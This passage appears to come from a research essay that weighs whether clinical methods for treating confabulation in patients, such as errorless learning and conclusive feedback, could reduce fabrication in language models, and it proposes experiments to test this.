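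A developer can remove a wrong answer by starting a new conversation, which a therapist cannot do with a patient's memory. Preventing and removing errors within a conversation is therefore a promising remedy for models.

### Results that would confirm or refute transfer

Each clinical method makes a different prediction about models:

| Clinical method | Result that would support transfer | Result that would count against it |
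|---|---|---|
| Errorless learning | In long conversations, models that see the answer at once make fewer later errors than models that guess before seeing it | Guessing first makes no difference |
| Conclusive feedback | Training with proof of each error reduces fabrication on new subjects without losing correct answers | Fabrication falls only through extra abstention, or only on the training subjects |
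| Practice at noticing errors | A model trained to catch one kind of error, such as slips in arithmetic, also fabricates fewer facts | Only the trained kind of error becomes rarer |
| Divided attention | Lowering familiarity within its natural range prevents fabrications about recognised names but keeps correct answers | It has no effect, or removes both equally |
| Outside records | Fixed lookups prevent more fabrications than letting the model decide when to search | The model does just as well when it decides |

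A positive result would show that a method transfers, but not that it works for the same reason. Triviño and colleagues propose recording patients' brain activity before and after treatment to see whether circuits for deliberate checking become active while the early fault remains. The tests in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* allow a similar comparison in models. If training teaches a model to use an existing familiarity signal, the signal should separate known from unknown names about as well as before training, but removing it should reduce abstention much more. If abstention improves but removing the signal has no more effect than before, the model has probably learned to rely on something else.

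Developers could also copy the Granada trial and add the comparison group it lacked. They would train one copy of a model on sessions like the patients', with proof of each error, and a second copy on the same sessions without the proof. They would then test both on new material. The experiment could show whether proof of error matters for models, though the question remains open for patients.
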